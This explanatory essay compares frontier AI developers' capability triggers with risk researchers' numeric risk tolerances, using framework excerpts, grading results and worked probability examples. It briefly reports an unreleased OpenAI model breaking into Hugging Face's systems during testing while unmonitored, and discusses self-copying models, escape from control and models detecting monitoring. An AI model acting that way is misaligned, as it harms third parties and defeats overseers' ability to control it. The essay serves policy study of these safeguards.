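# Why AI developers rely on capability triggers rather than numeric risk tolerances

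## Two ways to decide that an AI model is too dangerous

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Most publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and respond to severe risks from their models. These risks include a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help, criminals using a model to attack critical infrastructure, and a model escaping its operators' control. Much of this risk depends on a few decisions, chiefly whether to begin a large training run and whether to release a finished model.

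A company can set the threshold at which it stops or adds protection by what the model can do, or by how likely and how bad the resulting harm would be. Almost all developers have chosen capability. Many researchers who come to AI from risk management, the discipline behind the safety rules for reactors and airliners, think a company should also state numerically how much risk it will accept.

### Risk, triggers and tolerances

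*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-100 chance of an accident that kills ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills 100,000 both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Few people would treat those two risks as equal, and regulators who limit deaths usually set several pairs of likelihood and severity, often drawn as a curve showing the maximum accident frequency allowed at each death toll.

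A capability trigger, which many frameworks call a capability threshold, is a stated ability that calls for specified safety measures once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for biological and chemical weapons. It applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use biological or chemical weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. A trigger is one half of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has ability X, then protection Y must be in place, with delay if it is not.

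A numeric risk tolerance is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period. For the same danger, a developer might require that releasing the model raise the chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon in the coming year by no more than 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. This illustrative figure is adapted from Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk a company could be accepting when it releases a model. If every such acquisition led to an attack that killed a million people, the limit would permit 100 expected deaths a year.

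To apply the trigger, Anthropic has to find out whether its model gives a novice significant help. To apply the tolerance, it would also have to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon, how much the model would raise their chance of success (their "uplift"), and how often Anthropic's safeguards would stop them.

A framework can contain many numbers without stating a risk tolerance. Anthropic has a further trigger for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches when it can stand in for the scarce experts that a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes to the trigger describe a programme with millions of dollars, put the number of such experts in the hundreds, and set the scale of harm at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These details specify the ability and the severity of the harm fairly well, but not its likelihood.

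Koessler and colleagues compare training compute, capability and risk as measures for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the easiest to measure. A developer can count it exactly and forecast it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act uses it, presuming that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk. But compute is a proxy that matters only because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Capability is closer to the harm but harder to measure, since someone has to design tests and draw out the model's best performance. It is still a proxy, because the damage a capable model does depends on how many malicious people can access it, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Risk includes all of these factors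 and is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. They call risk thresholds the ideal but immature way to decide.

A company could use both rules together. It could choose a tolerance, then build a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's ability could lead to harm, with a probability for each step where possible. It could then use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance, and make that level the trigger. Staff would test for ability day to day, and the tolerance would be the reason for setting the trigger at that level. Much of the disagreement between developers and risk researchers is about whether triggers should be based on a numeric tolerance, and less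 about whether triggers are useful.

### What governments asked for

Governments did not settle which of the two approaches companies should use. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". "Intolerable" is a term from risk tolerance, but the text, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, lets a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. A company could therefore keep the promise with capability triggers alone. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, a month after the summit, the three companies that had published policies with thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had all defined them by capability.

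The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, puts more weight on capabilities. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, and signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter requires a company to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be defined by model capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company may add estimates of risk, such as a probability, or measures of how the model tends to behave, and it must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It may use other kinds of criteria instead only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one that the Code itself specifies.

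California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

### What the frameworks contain

The table compares six developers. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and the company is rewriting it. The table describes the 2025 editions for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has put nine versions into effect since September 2023, including a full rewrite in February 2026 that separated its own plans from its advice to the industry.

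| Developer and edition | What triggers action | Stated limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | None |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capability levels in three tracked categories | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | None |
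| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model would uniquely enable, or significantly help with, a listed catastrophic scenario | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on chosen tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None; the limits apply to the model's behaviour |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | None |

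xAI's figures look most like tolerances, but they are not. A model that answers fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions on a test might still be very dangerous, or hardly dangerous at all, depending on what the answers contain and who is asking.

OpenAI's model Astra shows how a capability trigger works in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI paused development of Astra after finding that it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met this threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could discover previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human directing the individual steps. It was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which required stronger safeguards. The finding about Astra's abilities was enough to trigger this requirement, without an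 estimate of how many attacks the model would make possible.

The same summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule tied to capability can fail when a developer underestimates a model in this way. This does not obviously favour numeric tolerances, since the same misjudgement would also have thrown off an estimate of probability. OpenAI responded with a capability trigger, making monitoring of every token (a fragment of text that a model processes) mandatory for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on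 models at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill.

Both companies have also begun to ask developers to argue for a model's safety, a requirement looser than a checklist and more demanding than a test score. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Anthropic recommends that, once a model passes the trigger for non-novel weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly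 more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it.

That recommendation is about likelihood and severity, so it is a kind of risk tolerance, but it expresses likelihood with an adverb instead of a number. Anthropic's published assessments are similar. Its policy requires it to analyse residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures, and the main claims of its *Risk Report* (2026) describe likelihood in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers, and another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Two readers could agree with both claims and still have estimates of the probability of catastrophe that differ tenfold.

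### How risk researchers graded them

The companies lost marks for wording of this kind in the most detailed comparison of frameworks so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, working at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management for AI, assessed the documents of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They published each score with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

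Their standard for analysing and evaluating risk begins with a tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as probability and severity. The company should then translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurable indicator, one for the level of risk and one for how well the protections work. These form if-then pairs, so that when the risk indicator reaches a set value, the protection indicator must reach its own set value. Risk modelling should show that each pair keeps residual risk below the tolerance, with a margin for surprises. If the protections cannot reach the required level, the company should commit to pausing. A capability trigger can serve as a risk indicator in this scheme, but the graders complain that the companies have not first set a tolerance.

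Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable quantitative or qualitative conditions.

The low scores partly reflect the disagreement over whether companies should give numeric probabilities. The grading criteria adapt a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the graders, had published with others earlier the same year, and a grader who expects a probability will mark down a company that has chosen not to give one. But the graders also faulted thresholds for lacking measurable conditions, which a company could state in words without giving a probability. They acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present in the document, not how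 good it was, that scoring involved judgement, and that a company may do more in practice than it writes down. They also graded the 2025 frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

One result depends less on how high the standard is set. A company that matched the best score among the 12 companies on every criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median. It would get 75% in risk governance, which covers matters such as audit and board oversight, but 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the group that includes tolerances and the lowest of the four. Stelling and colleagues suggest as one interpretation that governance can borrow from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be under development. In 2025, a company could improve its oversight largely by copying a competitor, but no competitor had earned even a quarter of the available marks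 for defining a risk tolerance.

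## The developers' case for capability triggers

The public argument for capability triggers dates from the autumn of 2023, and much of it came from outside the companies. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's promise to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to scale up models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week after the policy came out, ARC Evals, a non-profit now named METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, made the general case in an essay. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy by the level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and by the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

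Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the idea and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. He spoke for himself, but disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies began making a joint case in February 2025 with the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum is an industry body whose members that year included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

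### Testing an ability instead of forecasting a disaster

A developer can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, but not how likely the release is to end in catastrophe. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data from past flights and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that AI developers have no such record, that their systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and that it is hard to model how a new system and the society using it will interact.

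Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made his company's version of this argument at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he traced Anthropic's policy to the difficulty of measuring AI risks. He began with the speed of progress, which he attributed to the computing power available for AI, and said that this power was growing eightfold each year.

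Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes what a developer could test instead. His example of a trigger, or "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In footnotes, he suggested that this person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

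That 10% is a probability, but it is much easier to study than the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose 20 people a year try to build such a weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 10%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.2 a year to 2. If nobody tries, it stays at zero. An experiment with volunteers can give evidence about the chance of success. It can't show how many people will try or how many of them the police will catch, but a capability trigger doesn't require developers to estimate those numbers.

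Ideally, a developer would ask capable people without relevant training to build the weapon, give only some of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described easier substitutes. Volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. A human expert could play a future model and advise them over Slack. This would show where advice helps most, and testers could turn the transcripts into automated questions. The easiest option, and the most common in 2024, was to quiz the model on subjects such as chemistry and biology.

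The cheap tests are easier than the real task by design, so they are most informative when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer textbook questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that answers them all may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. As models improve and pass these tests, a developer needs the slower and more expensive experiments to find out whether a model has reached the trigger.

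An Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's first policy wrote in a 2023 forum post that testers could reliably establish what a model can do, given extra training and careful engineering. But nobody yet knew what measurements would show that a model capable of taking over was safe, since that depends on what the model would choose to do. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe from a misaligned model would have to cover both its abilities and its choices.

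METR cautioned that a policy of this kind would halt development at the right time only if the tests were accurate enough. It was not sure that anyone could build tests that caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

### Agreement without shared odds

People who disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on a trigger. METR hoped to appeal to both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. The essay as first published called this a pragmatic middle ground and proposed measuring AI systems' abilities instead of arguing about how likely the dangers were.

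In October 2023, Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on roughly their current path. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He still called responsible scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who thought these risks were far-fetched, manageable, or less important than keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

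A numeric tolerance would not have served that purpose. Under a limit of 1%, Karnofsky would have had to stop at once, because his lowest estimate of the risk was 10%. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would have carried on, and the two would still be arguing about the estimate. Under a capability trigger, they would both test the next model. As Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment paper, the worried person would expect the test to trigger strong protections soon, while the sceptic would expect to do little beyond the testing. Karnofsky added that such promises are easier to obtain because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones.

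Developers largely converged on capability triggers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) found slight variations on one biological trigger across the frameworks of the Forum's members. The trigger is met when a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, including those of smaller companies such as Magic and G42.

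Some of this agreement is only verbal. The companies' triggers refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that each developer must judge what its word requires. The companies also measure that help against different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. As public tools improve, the same model could provide a great deal of help by OpenAI's standard and very little by Amazon's. People who disagree about the odds may also accept the same wording and still want the trigger in different places. Karnofsky conceded that the framework was unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

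METR and Karnofsky also saw voluntary triggers as practice for regulation, not a substitute for it. Companies could try out tests and protections and learn which were practical, and regulators could then copy those. Karnofsky guessed in September 2024 that this might take about two years. The EU's Code of Practice, which requires capability tiers, followed ten months later.

### What to build, and by when

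A company's engineers can also use a trigger to decide what to work on. METR's first example was a model that could guide would-be terrorists through biology protocols. Its developer would need to stop users from getting this help and protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. If it could not stop users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft of the weights, it should secure them as well as possible and avoid developing more models with this ability until its security improved.

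METR's other example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Security is the most important safeguard against this ability, because the danger is that a copy runs outside the developer's control, where the developer's filters on users' requests no longer apply.

A single probability of catastrophe would not distinguish these two cases. If engineers learned only that a model's risk was twice the limit, they would not know whether to improve the filters or the security. This objection applies only to a number used on its own. If the tolerance were backed by a risk model, engineers could see which steps contribute most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would reduce it most.

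Not every capability trigger specifies a safeguard. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's framework left the company to choose protections case by case. METR thought that adequate safeguards for an AI that could cause human extinction might require major advances in basic science, in which case a policy could do little more than promise to pause indefinitely. Karnofsky also thought that if-then commitments suited a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents.

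Triggers also help companies time their preparations. A company that expects its models to reach a trigger in two years knows how long it has to hire people and build protections. Karnofsky quoted Anthropic's account that security and several other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. He hoped that companies would then compete on safeguards, since a company without them could not release its most powerful models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) adds that triggers also keep companies from investing in safeguards too early. A numeric tolerance could produce the same deadlines, but only after someone had worked out what level of ability would breach it.

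### A compromise, by the developers' own account

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the options and called capability triggers an "effective compromise" between training compute and risk, rather than the best measure of danger. Its reasons were much the same as those Koessler and colleagues had given the year before, in a paper the Forum cited.

The Forum also expected numeric limits to become more useful. Once robust methods of estimation exist, it wrote, risk thresholds could offer "a more direct foundation for decision-making", although setting them would still require a difficult discussion of values among many parties. The companies' joint position was therefore that numeric tolerances were premature rather than mistaken. But the Forum did not specify how good the estimates would have to be, so it is unclear what evidence would change the companies' practice. A year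 later, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) still described members' policies in terms of capability thresholds.

A trigger also does not settle how much protection is enough. In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum explained that once a model reaches a trigger, another threshold applies, which is whether its safeguards are good enough for the company to release it or train it further. The company has to weigh the model's abilities, the likely effectiveness of the safeguards and the resilience of society. The standard in OpenAI's framework was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and in Amazon's it was whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Developers that use capability triggers still have to decide how much risk to accept, but they do so when a model reaches a trigger, and they express the decision in words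 rather than numbers.

Developers also concede that capability is an indirect proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum warned that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. Two equally capable models can pose very different dangers if one company restricts access to vetted laboratories and the other publishes the weights. In its biosafety brief, the Forum added that information may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the shared biological trigger mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. Karnofsky similarly argued that sufficient restrictions on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

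### Starting from the outcome

Meta tried to address this weakness by working backwards from the harm. In its first framework, Meta (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes, then "threat scenarios" that might be sufficient to cause them, then the abilities a model would need for each scenario. The company said this would help it avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model because of one ability. The Forum calls this an outcome-based threshold and considers it a possible link between capability triggers and risk thresholds.

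One of Meta's outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small cells of such people gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. To make that possible, a model would need, for example, graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and skill in explaining technical material to non-experts.

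Meta would test for these abilities first. If the model lacked them, training would continue. If the model had them, Meta would investigate whether it could enable the scenario in practice, and might consider the attackers' budget and their access to restricted materials and laboratories. It would then assign the model to one of three levels:

- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift, and Meta may release it.
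- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not enable the whole scenario. Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without this particular model, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta would stop development.

Even if a model reached the critical level, Meta would look for remaining barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it could add them to the framework as new scenarios and lower the model's level to high.

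This procedure comes closer to measuring risk than a plain capability trigger because it accounts for obstacles unrelated to AI, but it still doesn't produce a probability. Meta wrote that evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to quantify uplift definitively, and left the judgement to experts and senior managers. The procedure also gives a company more opportunities to argue that a worrying model is safe. The word "uniquely" makes this easier, because if a competitor's model would help the attackers equally well, neither model is essential to the scenario.

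Meta has since lowered that bar. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This version also covers loss of control. Because many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, Meta instead chose failures of control as the outcomes, such as losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. It also listed abilities that could lead to those failures, such as a model's ability to tell that it is being monitored. The outcome-based threshold for loss of control, the danger hardest to link to a number of deaths, is therefore much like a capability trigger.

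The second version also treats Meta's inability to estimate a risk as a reason to hold a model back. Its critical level can include a model that introduces novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". Meta would continue developing such a model only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

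## The risk researchers' case for stating a number first

Researchers with a background in risk management began objecting to capability triggers within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. In October 2023, Siméon Campos, who later led the writing of SaferAI's risk management framework, compared METR's outline of a responsible scaling policy with ISO 31000, the general international standard for managing risk. Both call for limits, protections, tests and accountability. But under the standard, an organisation first decides how much and what type of risk it may take, and Campos found no such step in METR's outline. He argued that the new policies started with the symptoms of danger without specifying how much danger was acceptable.

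One of Campos's examples was a trigger METR had suggested for biological weapons. A model would reach it if most people with a life sciences degree could use the model to develop a weapon about as effectively as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the trigger required a majority, and whether it would be fine if only 10% of these people could do it. Without a limit on the likelihood of harm, nobody could answer. He also objected to Anthropic's description, in its policy, of certain models as "unlikely" to survive in the real world as self-copying programs. Without a number, outsiders could not tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky if such a model did survive.

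As a check, Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, AI specialists and risk management experts. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that particular governments would steal a model at Anthropic's third safety level, and the chance that the theft would lead to biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It would then publish its methods and results. When Campos asked forecasters and researchers he knew for the yearly chance that such a model would cause human extinction, their estimates ran as high as 5%. These people evidently did not think the policy had made such models safe, though an informal poll of acquaintances is poor evidence about the risk itself.

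One reader replied that he also found the policies insufficient but that enacting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. Campos expected the companies to lobby for a weak version instead.

### The tolerance inside a trigger

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* goes further, arguing that a company that sets a capability trigger is also choosing a risk tolerance, knowingly or not. The post describes a kind of conversation its writers often had about Anthropic's third safety level. Someone objects that the safeguards are too weak, because a particular threat could kill more than a million people and is quite likely. A colleague puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, since it would be hard to get much lower and inaction seems at least as risky. Testing the model's abilities could not settle this, because the two people disagree about the odds and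 perhaps about which odds are tolerable.

METR and Karnofsky valued triggers because people could agree on them without agreeing on the odds. SaferAI objects that the disagreement remains, hidden in the choice of trigger, and that outsiders cannot challenge that choice because the company has not published its reasoning.

SaferAI is right that any combination of trigger and safeguards leaves some risk, and that a company adopting the combination accepts that risk. But the company may have no idea how large the risk is, in which case stating a tolerance would require it to make a new judgement, not just disclose one it had already made. SaferAI suspects that some developers already estimate this risk privately but withhold the numbers because they seem unserious, though it offers no evidence for this.

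### Deriving a trigger from a tolerance

SaferAI proposes that companies set the risk tolerance first and derive the capability trigger from it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could be done.

Suppose a company decides that releasing a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, once each, with or without the model. When the chances are this small, the added chance of a successful attack is very nearly the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in each attempt's chance of success. The company can therefore divide its tolerance by 50:

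1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 2/1,000,000

The model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than two in a million. The trigger is the level of ability that would raise it by that much.

No practical experiment could detect such a small change. Even if volunteers could attempt the whole attack, testers would expect only one extra success in every 500,000 attempts. The company has to break the attack into steps instead and find out where the model helps.

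Suppose attackers must obtain materials without alerting the police, make the weapon, and release it effectively enough to kill 1,000 people. One group in 100 obtains the materials, and one finished weapon in 500 kills that many people. Without the model, groups that have the materials succeed in making the weapon 5% of the time. An attempt's overall chance of success is the product of the three steps:

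1/100 × 5% × 1/500 = 1 in a million

If the model helps only with making the weapon, and raises the chance of success at that step from 5% to 15%, the product becomes three in a million. That is a rise of two in a million, exactly what the tolerance allows. The company can then define its trigger as the ability to add ten percentage points to the chance that a group that has the materials will succeed in making the weapon. Testers could look for an effect of that size in a laboratory trial like the one Karnofsky described.

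They could also consult specialists to link the trigger to tests that are easier to run. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a procedure for cyberattacks. Researchers show security experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve, then ask how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a preliminary demonstration using Cybench, a standard set of cybersecurity tasks. For the invented weapon, the company would look for the task difficulty at which biologists' estimates reached 15%. Its staff could then run the tasks on each new model without repeating the whole calculation.

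A full analysis would cover many kinds of attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's procedure in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the danger, varying the attacker, the target and the method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
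3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on a set of tasks.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times, which produces a spread of possible results. A company could say, for example, that it is 90% confident that a model with a certain score would lead to more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. It would still have to decide how confident it needs to be that the risk is below its tolerance.

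A model could also change the risk in ways that a test of its help with one step would miss. If its release increased the number of groups trying from 50 to 75, the risk would reach the same tolerance when the chance of making the weapon was 10%, not 15%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by letting AI change the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm from each success. It also scales the result by how the developer releases the model. Publishing the weights can produce a higher figure than offering the model only through the developer's servers, because users with the weights can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

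The derivation depends heavily on quantities that the company cannot test. If 500 groups attempted an attack each year instead of 50, a model at the 15% trigger would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, ten times the tolerance. An outsider who saw only the trigger could not tell which of these risks the company meant to accept. If the company published its calculation, the outsider could at least dispute the assumed number of groups.

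### Pairing abilities with safeguards

The example so far has no safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds them through the if-then pairs that Stelling and colleagues later used as a grading standard. Each pair consists of a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks, and a key control indicator, such as how often users get past the protections in a month. Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the level of protection determines the third.

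Suppose a more capable model raised the chance of making the invented weapon from 5% to 45%. That increase of 40 percentage points is four times what the tolerance allows. The company could still release the model if its safeguards kept at least 75% of malicious groups from getting its help. The pair would be a 45% success rate in the laboratory trial and that level of safeguards. SaferAI's fictional example pairs a score of 60% on Cybench with the third level in a published series of security levels, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

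Campos and colleagues observe that, in practice, developers have few protections against the most consequential risks. The level of protection is often more or less fixed, and a company can mainly adjust how capable a model it builds. Their framework takes its if-then logic from Karnofsky and adds a calculation showing why a particular protection is enough for a particular ability.

The framework also treats the tolerance as a budget that a company divides among the dangers its models create. A company that wanted to concentrate on coding could assign more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. The American space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, it later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The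 total barely changed, but a launch could now carry more of one danger if it carried less of another.

Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of this work before the final training run. Developers can set the tolerance, build the risk models and choose the pairs in advance, using past trends to predict which abilities a larger model will have. During training, they would mainly measure the indicators and look for dangers they had missed. Starting early would give them time to build protections and let them settle the standard before a release deadline puts pressure on them to relax it.

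SaferAI acknowledges in its framework that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given protection keeps risk below a tolerance. For models that might cause harm on their own initiative, a company would need positive evidence that they won't. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that provides strong evidence of this for language models. As a first step, they would let companies describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, such as a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

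SaferAI cites the history of nuclear power as its reason for starting anyway. It says the first estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and better understand how reactors fail. This history supports publishing early estimates more strongly than it supports letting them decide whether a company may proceed.

Companies have adopted parts of the scheme. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 2025, Google DeepMind scored highest for justifying its pairs, at 50%, because it linked recommended levels of security to the harm that could follow if a model were stolen. But no company scored above 10% for quantifying its protections against misuse. A company could do this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, for instance by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its safeguards succeed.

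### A number that informs the decision

Koessler and colleagues want companies to define tolerances too, but would give the tolerances less weight. A company would use its tolerance to help set capability triggers, then rely mainly on the triggers, and partly on the tolerance, when deciding whether to train or release a model.

If the company in the worked example learned that 500 groups were trying each year, SaferAI's approach would require a lower trigger or stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would let the company keep its trigger if it had good reason to distrust the new estimate, or if the ability covered by the trigger brought substantial benefits. They would also give the tolerance a limited direct role, in case a trigger was badly chosen or outdated. If the estimated risk exceeded the tolerance, the company might have to commission further tests involving outsiders, or notify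 its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

The risk researchers give five reasons for having tolerances. The main one is that a tolerance refers directly to harm to society, whereas a trigger may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company with a tolerance might therefore release some models sooner. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warned that this could make triggers too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

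A tolerance also lets a company hold different dangers to the same limit, for example by measuring the risks from both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths. If it sets each trigger separately, it may accept far more risk from one danger than from another without noticing, and spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without setting a limit.

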